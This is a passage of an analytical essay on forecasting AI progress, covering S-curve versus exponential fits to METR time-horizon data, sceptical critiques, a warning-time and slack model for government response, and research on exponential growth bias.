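People who hold a third view question an assumption behind the first two, that AI progress follows a clear trend which a sensible person would extend. They think an official could study the trend carefully and still reasonably decline to act on it, because growth trends often bend and many of the people who extend this one have a financial interest in AI.

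### Why a slowdown is hard to see coming

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an *S-curve*, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard version, called the logistic or sigmoid curve, is steepest at its *turning point*, which is at half the ceiling. If E is the value an exponential would reach and K is the ceiling, this curve's value is E ÷ (1 + E/K). While E is small compared with K, the two curves are almost the same.

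The table starts with a time horizon of 4 minutes and an eight-month doubling time. All values are in minutes.

| Months | Exponential | S-curve with an 8-hour ceiling | S-curve with an 80-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 32 | 64 | 56 | 63 |
| 48 | 256 | 167 | 243 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 327 | 844 |
| 80 | 4,096 | 430 | 2,210 |

After 48 months, the curve with the 8-hour ceiling is 35% below the exponential, but measurement error can be larger than that gap. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. An analyst with data like that might not be able to tell the curves apart until around the turning point in month 55, when the exponential (E) reaches the 8-hour ceiling (K). So analysts may not learn which curve is right until it is too late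 to prepare.

METR doesn't fit an S-curve partly because small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that the trend has no ceiling.

A slowdown also has to come early enough to matter. With an 80-hour ceiling, AI reaches 8 hours only about a month later than it would on the exponential, so a government worried about 8-hour systems would gain almost no extra time. An S-curve is a reason to wait only if its ceiling is below the dangerous level, and the early data provide very little evidence of where the ceiling is.

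### An S-curve in METR's own data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the exponential trend. It fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had also considered an S-curve, but its fit put the turning point far in the future.

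The two groups measure error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fit their S-curve by minimizing the squared error in minutes, so a 10% error on a two-hour horizon (12 minutes) counts as 144. Predicting 5 minutes for a model with a 1-minute horizon counts as only 16, though the prediction is five times too high. Their fit therefore depends mostly on the newest models, whose horizons had been rising by a fairly steady number of minutes a month, as in the middle of an S-curve. The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair when the curves were fitted to minimize different errors.

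They also offer a theory of why progress might slow. They treat a model's ability as the product of its base ability and its reasoning skill, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. If reasoning improves rapidly as base ability levels off, the product can still look exponential. They estimate that base ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. After that, progress would level off without another breakthrough of similar size. They still consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say their goal was to show how fragile the forecasts are.

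The simple S-curve fit later measurements poorly. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point, so its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes should have been more than half the ceiling, which puts the ceiling below about 4.6 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put that model, which wasn't in Ge and colleagues' data, at 4 hours 49 minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the estimate was very uncertain and METR had changed its set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. The exponential was probably too low as well. A horizon doubling every seven months from GPT-5's would have reached only about 4 hours by February. Ge and colleagues were right that the forecasts were fragile, but waiting would have been a mistake in this case.

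Their two-part theory is harder to test. Its forecast is nearly the same as METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levels off afterwards. In January, METR noted that its updated test contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So the best-known measure of AI progress reached the limit of its reliable range about two months before the forecasts diverged.

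### Fast progress and accelerating progress

A report that AI progress isn't accelerating may still describe a very steep trend. Progress accelerates, in the sense that matters here, only if the time horizon's doubling time gets shorter. A time horizon that doubles every eight months gains more minutes each year, but its doubling time is constant.

Anthropic's statements about its own research are easy to misread in this way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report dated 9 June on how the company tested the model, describes no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in Anthropic's progress. According to the card, AI was still speeding up the work, but by well short of a doubling. The measure also excludes any speedup that came from human researchers. The same card calls Mythos 5 the most capable model Anthropic had trained. The model was about as far above the old trend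 line as Mythos Preview had been in April, which again pointed to a one-off jump.

Anthropic asks what caused a speedup because it is looking for the start of a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, but it kept the details secret. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By its estimate, doubling the pace through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger.

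In May, an outside review by METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its finding on automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the risk.

Later cards reached the same conclusion with less confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, still found no sustained doubling, but it mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration" and warned that Anthropic would struggle to measure a very recent speedup. In November, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 still placed the model below the threshold, even though METR had found that progress inside the company was nearly twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

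In June there was decent evidence that progress was fast but steady. By November that view was much harder to defend, and the speedup had presumably begun before anyone could measure it. Officials who wait for proof of acceleration will get it late. They may not need that proof to start preparing, because even at a steady eight-month doubling time, the 16-minute system in the earlier example reaches 8 hours in 39 months. Halving the doubling time shortens that to about 20 months, which makes preparation more urgent.

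### Who is extending the line

Many sceptics think policymakers pay too much attention to AI forecasts, especially those from companies. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, points out that AI companies need investors to believe in AGI and that politicians with hard problems want to believe in it too. He cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. He also complains that the meaning of AGI keeps changing. In one interview, a former White House adviser and a journalist went from defining it as AI that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better, to defining it as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio says would include calculators.

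Kris Shrishak, a technologist who works on policy, describes an open letter warning European officials that tech chiefs' claims reflect "their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the narrower criticism that officials already base important decisions on questionable readings of test results. They say officials should ask whether a test supports the specific claim a company bases on it. For instance, a high score on graduate exams may not show that a system reasons like a graduate.

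These criticisms are stronger against forecasts of AGI than against warnings about particular abilities. A ministry worried about hacking doesn't need to know whether scaling will lead to AGI, and METR doesn't sell AI models. Later evidence has also weakened some sceptical claims. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes AI as able only to reflect, compress and remix what people have already created. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was finding previously unknown flaws in real software with very little human help. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* seems more accurate in finding both real breakthroughs and inflated valuations.

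A company can also have reasons to understate what its AI can do. Anthropic benefits when investors expect powerful AI, but it also avoids trouble when it finds that its models fall below its own danger threshold. An official who discounts everything companies say would have discounted the reassuring system cards too. Independent testing helps with both biases.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and question whether technical expertise can settle the matter. They think long-range forecasts of AI depend mainly on beliefs about how history works. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new one to take over whenever an old one flattens, so that overall growth stays exponential. Ge and colleagues also describe overlapping S-curves but don't assume that the next one will arrive on time, and a chart of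 past models can't show which view is right.

The historian Henry Adams made this kind of forecast more than a century ago. He noticed that coal output kept doubling, turned this into a general law of acceleration, and predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini also describe UN Secretary-General António Guterres's response to a 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives about the risk of extinction. Within two weeks he was presenting it as the view of experts in general, though experts were deeply divided. His quick response counts against the view that officials always notice too late, although it doesn't show that they prepare for the risks they hear about.

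Their critique is weaker against short-range forecasts. Predicting that a trend will continue for another year or two requires only the assumption that it won't break right away, not a theory of history. Officials make the same assumption about inflation or school enrolment.

### Fast progress with slow effects

The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason not to rush. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and that the last is limited by how quickly people and organizations can change. Factories gained little from electricity when owners first swapped steam engines for electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the new technology. If AI spreads this slowly, governments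 can watch its effects and adjust, even if time horizons keep doubling.

This argument is persuasive about hospitals and most offices, but less so about dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. A single criminal group can use a hacking system, and an AI company can use its own models for research, without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganize.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that they don't mean AI will be unimportant. In late 2025 they wrote a joint piece with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if AGI in a strong sense were developed and deployed soon, and that governments should get better at tracking what AI companies are doing.

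### Steering a technology before its effects are known

The philosopher David Collingridge described a more general problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem would be dust from untarred roads. Noticing cars early didn't help the commission foresee traffic deaths or suburbs built around driving.

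The dilemma explains how someone like Amodei could see AI's growth clearly and still hesitate over strict rules. A government can also lose by acting early, for instance if it spends its political capital on a problem that turns out to be minor. But waiting is more dangerous when a technology improves quickly, because the time between learning about a harm and losing control of it may be short.

Collingridge thought governments should prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than do nothing until they know more. For AI, that favors hiring people who can test models and requiring companies to report what they find. Both would be useful if the trend continues and would cost little if it flattens. A ban or a huge building programme is much harder to justify with a forecast that could be years off.

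### Plateaus

A temporary flattening could itself be dangerous. Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that politicians lose interest in AI safety during a plateau. People who predicted rapidly growing risks seem to have raised a false alarm, and companies press governments to remove rules that might be holding back a recovery. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and more people come to rely on AI products. When developers find a better method, they can apply all the extra computing power at once, and the new systems reach users who are ready to adopt them.

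Suppose the time horizon stalls at 2 hours for two years, then catches up within six months to where it would have been if it had kept doubling every eight months. It would double 3.75 times in those six months, reaching about 27 hours. The jump would look enormous compared with the flat years, and it would come just when officials had moved on to something else. It would do more harm than a jump during steady growth, when at least some people would be preparing.

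Leicht wants people who warn about AI to admit that plateaus are possible, and governments to build expertise that doesn't depend on any one forecast. A hedged warning is easier to ignore, but an advocate who has allowed for a plateau will be more credible if one occurs. Building this kind of expertise fits Collingridge's advice, and it is one of the few policies that can be supported both by people who expect exponential growth to continue and by people who expect an S-curve.

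Leicht published this in August 2024, six weeks before OpenAI released the first version of o1. According to Ge and colleagues, many researchers thought around then that AI was levelling off. But METR's time horizons show no plateau in 2024, when the doubling time was getting shorter, so officials who relaxed that summer would have been reacting to expert opinion rather than to a measured slowdown.

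## How warning time, attention and response time combine

Each of these views depends on how many months governments have and how many they would take to act effectively. Stating the two numbers separately makes it easier to see where people disagree.

*Warning time* is the time between now and the date at which a trend reaches a level that matters. If that level is M times today's and the trend doubles every D months, then

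warning time = D × log₂ M

because log₂ M is the number of doublings still to come. Governments use up some of this time before they take the trend seriously (the *attention lag*) and more of it between then and having a working policy or safeguard (the *response time*). Whatever remains is *slack*:

slack = warning time − attention lag − response time

If slack is negative, the response comes too late.

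Economists have long divided delays in a similar way. Milton Friedman, quoted in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), separated the delay before anyone recognizes a need for action, the delay before they act and the delay before the action has effects. Response time covers the last two, since a law does little until an agency has hired people to enforce it.

If AI suddenly improves by a factor of k, the level that matters is M ÷ k times the new level, so the jump shortens warning time by D × log₂ k months. The jump changes the outcome only if it turns slack from positive to negative.

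### A worked example

In the earlier hacking example, AI goes from 16-minute tasks to 8-hour ones. That makes M = 30, and with D = 8 months the warning time is 39 months. Suppose a response takes 18 months, and a fourfold jump moves AI from 16-minute tasks to 64-minute ones overnight, which shortens the warning time by 16 months.

The response time, the attention lags and the size of the jump are assumptions, not estimates. Eighteen months may be too short for a major law, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A government could issue an emergency order much faster.

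With no attention lag, the jump cuts slack from 21 months to 5, and the response is still in time. With a 12-month lag, the jump cuts slack from 9 months to −7, which makes the response late. With a 24-month lag, slack is −3 months even without the jump, so the response is late either way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks at eight months in November 2025 and had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the faster rate, warning time is 23 months, and the fourfold jump shortens it by 9 months.

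| Attention lag | Slack, D = 8 | After the jump, D = 8 | Slack, D = 4.7 | After the jump, D = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| 12 months | 9 months | −7 | −7 | −16 |
| 24 months | −3 months | −19 | −19 | −28 |

A jump therefore matters most for moderately attentive decision-makers. With an eight-month doubling time, the fourfold jump changes whether a government acts in time only if its lag is between about 5 and 21 months. With a shorter lag, it would act in time despite the jump, and with a longer one it would be late even without it. Someone who thinks governments will act in time unless there is a jump is assuming either a lag in that range or a jump of more than about sixfold, which would make even a government with no lag too late.

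How much attention counts as middling depends on the doubling time. If it is 4.7 months, the jump decides the outcome only for governments that take the trend seriously within five months, which is very quick by ordinary standards. If it is below about 3.7 months, an 18-month response is late even when a government takes the trend seriously immediately and there is no jump. Shortening the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months also removes 16 months of warning, as much as the fourfold jump did, although the curve stays smooth.

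### When the jump itself gets attention

A fixed attention lag is unrealistic if a jump alarms people, as Claude Mythos Preview seems to have done. Suppose the fourfold jump happened today and ended the lag at once. With D = 8, every government in the table would have five months of slack. The one with a 12-month lag would lose four months of slack instead of 16. The one with a 24-month lag would go from three months late to five months early. A jump helps whenever it shortens the attention lag by more than it shortens the warning time.

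The jump has to come early to do this. If it came a year from now, it could remove only half of the 24-month lag, and the response would be seven months late instead of three. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, so by this calculation it helped any government it alerted more than seven months earlier than steady progress would have.

Officials may also react to a particular level of ability, however long AI takes to reach it. Suppose they will act once AI can do one-hour hacking tasks. On the eight-month trend, AI reaches that level in 15 months, and the 8-hour system arrives 24 months later, which gives officials 6 months of slack. A fourfold jump today would take AI past one hour immediately and leave 23 months. Slack would shrink by less than a month, because officials would act sooner as well as the 8-hour system arriving sooner. An eightfold jump, to about two hours,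 would leave only 15 months and make officials three months late. For such officials, a jump is harmful if it takes AI well past the level at which they would have reacted.

At the extreme, some officials wait until the harm occurs to start responding. Their attention lag equals the whole warning time, so they are 18 months late whether or not there is a jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, suggests tying labor-market policies to measured effects such as displacement and lower wages, but acknowledges that this works only if the disruption takes years. If AI automated a lot of office work quickly, workers would have no protection when they most needed it.

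### When the trend speeds up

The doubling time may also shrink. If the next doubling takes eight months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the 8-hour system arrives in about 27 months instead of 39, and a government with a 12-month lag is three months late instead of nine months early. An official who measured today's doubling time correctly but assumed it would hold would expect the system a year too late.

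*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers the much larger speedup that could follow if companies fully automated AI research. The speedup depends on r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. At r = 1 the two cancel out and the pace of progress stays the same, while above 1 it accelerates. The paper cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A doubling that used to take eight months would then take about 24 days.

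Those conditions may not hold. Experiments may need more computing power as models grow, and a single training run can take three months or more. But when METR examined Anthropic, it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this, according to findings quoted by Mowshowitz.

A jump and a speedup can also arrive together. Epoch AI found that on three of the four measures of AI ability it examined, which included METR's time horizon, reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. In the worked example, a fourfold jump leaves 23 months at the old pace, but less than 12 if the pace also doubles. In that case, a government that reacted to the jump immediately would still be six months late. So it is risky to treat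 a jump as a useful alarm before knowing what comes after it. AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The time available to respond can shrink even while AI development is paused. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause agreed between two countries. He calculates something like slack by subtracting the paused country's delay in responding from the time its rival would need to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly restarted, the faster it would advance. In his example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 after two years. The inputs come from a hypothetical scenario, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

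The error could also go the other way. If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate progress on real work, the doubling time for real attacks might be 16 months, which would make the warning time 79 months. A fourfold jump would shorten that by 32 months, to 47, so a government with a 24-month lag could still respond in time. Anyone who distrusts the benchmarks therefore has reason to worry less about both jumps and slow officials.

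### Hidden systems and unknown thresholds

Warning time is measured from the best existing system, which may not be public. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge how fast AI is progressing because most research happens inside AI companies.

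METR's November findings drew on three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training the earliest of them in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An official who learned about that model from METR's report was therefore about four months behind. With a 4.7-month doubling time, that delay would use up most of the five months of slack that a perfectly attentive government has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so even outsiders who read the report saw only part of the evidence.

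Errors in measuring today's level usually affect warning time less than errors in the doubling time, which apply to every remaining doubling and so matter more when the dangerous level is far away. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, or eight months of warning when D = 8. The uncertainty is larger for the newest models. The interval Lee reports for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to 30 months of warning at the same rate.

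The dangerous level may be unknown. AISI says its results can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well it would do against defended, real-world systems. People may also recognize a threshold only after AI has passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even when a level is precisely defined, it can be hard to predict when AI will reach it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, extended the trend to month-long tasks and got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. That three-year range is twice the length of the 18-month response.

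This uncertainty weakens the conclusion about middling attentiveness. Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to be 2 hours, 8 hours or 32 hours, with D = 8 and the same 18-month response. A government with no attention lag is ready in time in all three cases without a jump, and in two after a fourfold jump. With a 12-month lag, the jump reduces the number of cases in which it is ready from two to one, and with a 24-month lag, from one to none. The jump therefore lowers the chance of being ready by about 33 percentage points for all three governments, including the one with a 24-month lag, which would probably have been late anyway.

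### Partial responses

Being late is also a matter of degree. With D = 8, the government with a 24-month lag is three months late without the jump and 19 months late with it. If criminals use the 8-hour system to attack hospitals throughout that time, the jump adds 16 months of attacks. The jump makes no difference only if the damage is done almost as soon as the system exists.

Some measures can give a government more time to prepare a full response. A developer can restrict access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which may keep the ability from most criminals until someone releases a similar open-weight model (one that anyone can download). AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking, and its later tests found a narrower gap. Six extra months would be enough if the response were three months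 late, but not if it were seven. Restricting access also doesn't reduce the risks from a company using the model for its own research.

Governments can also shorten the response time. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing safeguards in advance and activating them as evidence comes in, because legal and institutional protections can take years to set up. Suppose a government with a 12-month attention lag had already drafted its rules and hired its testers, so it could respond in 6 months instead of 18. It would gain 12 months of slack, as much as if it had noticed the trend immediately. With an eight-month doubling time, it would then be ready five months early even after the fourfold jump. With a 4.7-month doubling time, it would be ready in time without the jump but four months late with it.

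## Whether people, including experts, underestimate accelerating growth

These calculations assumed that attention lags behind growth. One possible cause of a real lag is that people misjudge compounding growth even with the numbers in front of them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s and found large errors among people making quick guesses. It is less clear that officials with expert staff make the same errors. Forecasters who follow AI closely have also often made forecasts that were too low, but not always because they assumed linear growth.

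### Extending a series of numbers

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people an index of air pollution for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some participants predicted the index five years later, and others predicted when it would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should be about 22,000 five years later. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the task, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Extending a straight line through the last two numbers gives 613, less than 3% of the correct answer.

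The errors fit a simple model. If a series grows as e^(bx), where x is the year, people continue it roughly as though the exponent were only a fraction β of its true size. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that β is typically below 0.2. At β = 0.2, people continue the series as though its doubling time were five times as long. The imaginary pollution grew about as fast as AI's hacking ability, which doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. Officials who made the same mistake about hacking would treat the eight-month doubling time as 40 months, and would expect the 8-hour system in about 16 years instead of 39 months.

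The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann pointed out in 2022 that the numbers in the 1975 study don't exactly follow an exponential function and that pollution doesn't have to grow exponentially. A participant who expected it to level off wasn't necessarily making a mistake. But later experiments found the same bias with compound interest, where the growth rule is part of the question.

People misjudge growth in different ways. When the psychologists Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked participants how they had estimated the effect of economic growth, about a third said they had multiplied the yearly rate by the number of years, like the straight-line reader in the earlier example. Others did this and then added something for compounding, usually too little, and some more or less guessed.

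Wagenaar and Timmers found that participants judged growth better from the series 3, 20, 148 than from 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, although both series covered the same period. The shorter series made the change look more dramatic. This suggests that someone who looks at AI once every two years might judge the trend better than someone who reads about every new model, which fits the worry that people get used to each small step.

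Feedback helps people predict growth, but mostly one step ahead. In one study, participants made 100 predictions about a single series, saw the right answer after each, and became very accurate. When they had to predict two steps ahead before seeing any answers, their average error was still small, but about ten times as large. An official who is good at predicting what next season's AI models will do may still be bad at predicting three years ahead.

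### Loans

People lose nothing by guessing wrong in a laboratory, but the bias is also associated with how they manage their own money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) compared American households' errors on a question about interest rates with their financial behavior. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other characteristics. They also used financial advice more and benefited more from it.

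Interest rates are a good test because the true rate on a loan can be much higher than it looks. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays it in twelve monthly instalments of $107.58 pays $291 in interest. The true annual rate is 50%, because the borrower has the full $1,000 only for the first month. Simply dividing the interest by the amount borrowed gives 29%, which is 21 percentage points too low. *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* (Stango and Zinman) found a larger error, with the typical consumer underestimating a 50% rate by about 30 percentage points.

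This correlation doesn't prove that the bias causes people to borrow. It does suggest that ordinary experience doesn't correct the bias, because most adults have borrowed or saved for years. Paying people more for accuracy doesn't seem to correct it either. Teichman and Zamir describe a study that raised the maximum reward from $15 to $75 and found no effect.

### Coronavirus cases and what corrected the error

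The best evidence on public policy comes from the second half of March 2020, when American coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with American participants.

In the first, people guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%, though they didn't generally underestimate the size of the outbreak. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Because the study asked about past days, some of the error may have come from not following the news rather than from misjudging growth.

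In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. Their guesses curved upward more than those of participants who read no warning, and they supported social distancing more.

The third study is the most relevant to AI because participants had to predict future cases, and all of them were told the current number and the doubling time. They estimated the number of cases 15 days later, which is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. One group estimated the final number directly. The other estimated it in five three-day steps, and its final estimates were 173% higher. This group also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly, and a statistical analysis suggested that its higher estimates explained the difference in support.

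So telling people the doubling time wasn't enough, even though it was the only fact they needed. A briefing that gives the doubling time of AI's time horizon as eight months might therefore help less than one that lists the time horizon after each doubling. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found no benefit from asking participants to estimate each year in turn, but their participants had to work out the growth rate themselves, and each step was more than a doubling.

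The effects on support for distancing were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.019 in the second study and 0.024 in the third). Lammers and colleagues suggest that their instructions worked where earlier ones had failed because the virus was a personal threat and constantly in the news. AI may not feel that urgent to most people. But the result doesn't seem to depend on American politics or the panic of the first wave. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) found a similarly strong bias among German students in November 2020, and a simple educational intervention again reduced it and increased approval of restrictions.

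### Education, expertise and charts

Training in mathematics or economics does not eliminate the tendency to underestimate growth. In Christandl and Fetchenhauer's study, about 90% of participants underestimated a true figure of 238.64%, and only 10–15% came anywhere near it, according to a passage quoted by Econlib (2009). Students who had taken relevant economics courses still underestimated growth, though by less than others. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, says the bias occurs even among people with advanced education in mathematics.

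Tools help only if people use them properly. One study found no difference between participants who had to use a calculator or pencil and paper and those who weren't allowed to. In another, people could use spreadsheets and still showed the bias. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) found that people overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, with or without a spreadsheet. This overconfidence may do more damage than the bias itself, because an official who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to ask an analyst.

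People can know about the bias and still have it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, at least 83% of participants who were asked thought other people would underestimate the number of cases, but the participants then showed the same bias themselves. Giving them doubling times instead of growth rates reduced the bias. METR and AISI already report AI progress as doubling times, so they are probably using the better format.

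Another common suggestion is to use a chart with a *logarithmic scale*, where each doubling takes up the same height. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, so people's habit of extending straight lines gives the right answer. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each made predictions from 20 charts. They underestimated most on ordinary charts of growth that was already well advanced, while their predictions on logarithmic charts were close to the correct values at growth rates of around 31%. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people made more mistakes when describing what a logarithmic chart showed, although ordinary charts misled them more about future growth.

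Better predictions also may not change which policies people support. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* reports that the choice of scale affected policy views, but *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on support for confinement. An agency should probably make its forecasts with logarithmic charts and explain them with a plain list of dates.

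Showing people a falling series instead of a rising one also reduced the error in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. About a quarter of those who saw numbers then answered correctly. For AI, this could mean reporting how quickly the cost of using a system for a fixed task is falling.

### Whether anyone has tested officials

There is very little direct evidence on policymakers. Of the experiments they review, Teichman and Zamir single out only the 1975 study as testing policymakers, because its participants included members of Pennsylvania's Joint Conservation Committee. Lammers and colleagues cite that study among those that found the bias even in people who were good at mathematics or had experience with growth processes. But it is weak evidence for claims about ministers, and none of these experiments tested how a whole government department forecasts.

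Researchers have tested politicians for other biases. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014) describes an experiment in which politicians made risky choices and did no better than anyone else. PoliSciData's *Politicians Not Immune* summarizes a study of serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, who were as prone as ordinary citizens, or more prone, to several decision-making errors. Since politicians share these weaknesses, they are probably not unusually good at judging compound growth.

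However, a government doesn't have to rely on a politician's intuition. Epidemiologists can put a doubling time into a model, and governments made more use of them as the pandemic went on. The bias is most likely to do harm before anyone has asked for a model. It can also affect policy through voters, because a minister who understands the growth may still hesitate to spend money on a problem that looks small to the public. Teichman and Zamir think either effect could systematically delay laws, but they admit that nobody can yet make strong causal claims about this.

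### Computing the growth and accepting the result

People may also calculate how fast something will grow and then refuse to believe the result. Meikle and Bonner, in *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), studied both problems for AI in two experiments with several hundred Americans. They found that people underestimated AI's future abilities because they underestimated exponential growth, and that people rejected unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. In one question, participants were asked to imagine AI equalling human intelligence in 20 years and say how positive they felt about that future.

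If a participant says that AI's abilities will double every two years, that implies ten doublings, or a 1,024-fold increase, in 20 years. Had a researcher supplied the rate, the participant could reject this conclusion by rejecting the rate, but a participant who chose the rate needs another reason to reject the conclusion.

Meikle and Bonner think the reason is often *motivated reasoning*, believing something because one wants it to be true. Meikle gives the example of a healthy person who faces a 40% lifetime risk of cancer but estimates it at 20%. He says most people don't want AI to be smarter than humans, so they conclude that it won't happen.

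Other explanations are possible. A participant might accept ten doublings in computing power, or in some test score, and reasonably deny that this would make AI smarter than people. Someone might predict a growth rate for the near future and expect it to fall later. And a person who has named a growth rate may never have worked out what it comes to over 20 years, which would still be an error of arithmetic. Even the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, which announced the research, contains such an error, quoting Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

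A list of future doublings could correct a minister's arithmetic, but it would do little for one who had already seen the list and disliked what it implied. In the coronavirus studies, correcting people's arithmetic increased support for lockdowns, which were unpleasant, so at least some people accept bad news once they understand it. But a lockdown was a definite action with an obvious purpose, whereas people who accept that AI will become extremely capable may still have no idea which policies to support.

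### Forecasters who study AI

None of this shows that specialists are biased, since they look at the data and understand doubling times. Grey and Segerie (2025) nevertheless say in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Forecasting contests are a better check than anecdotes because participants record numerical predictions in advance.

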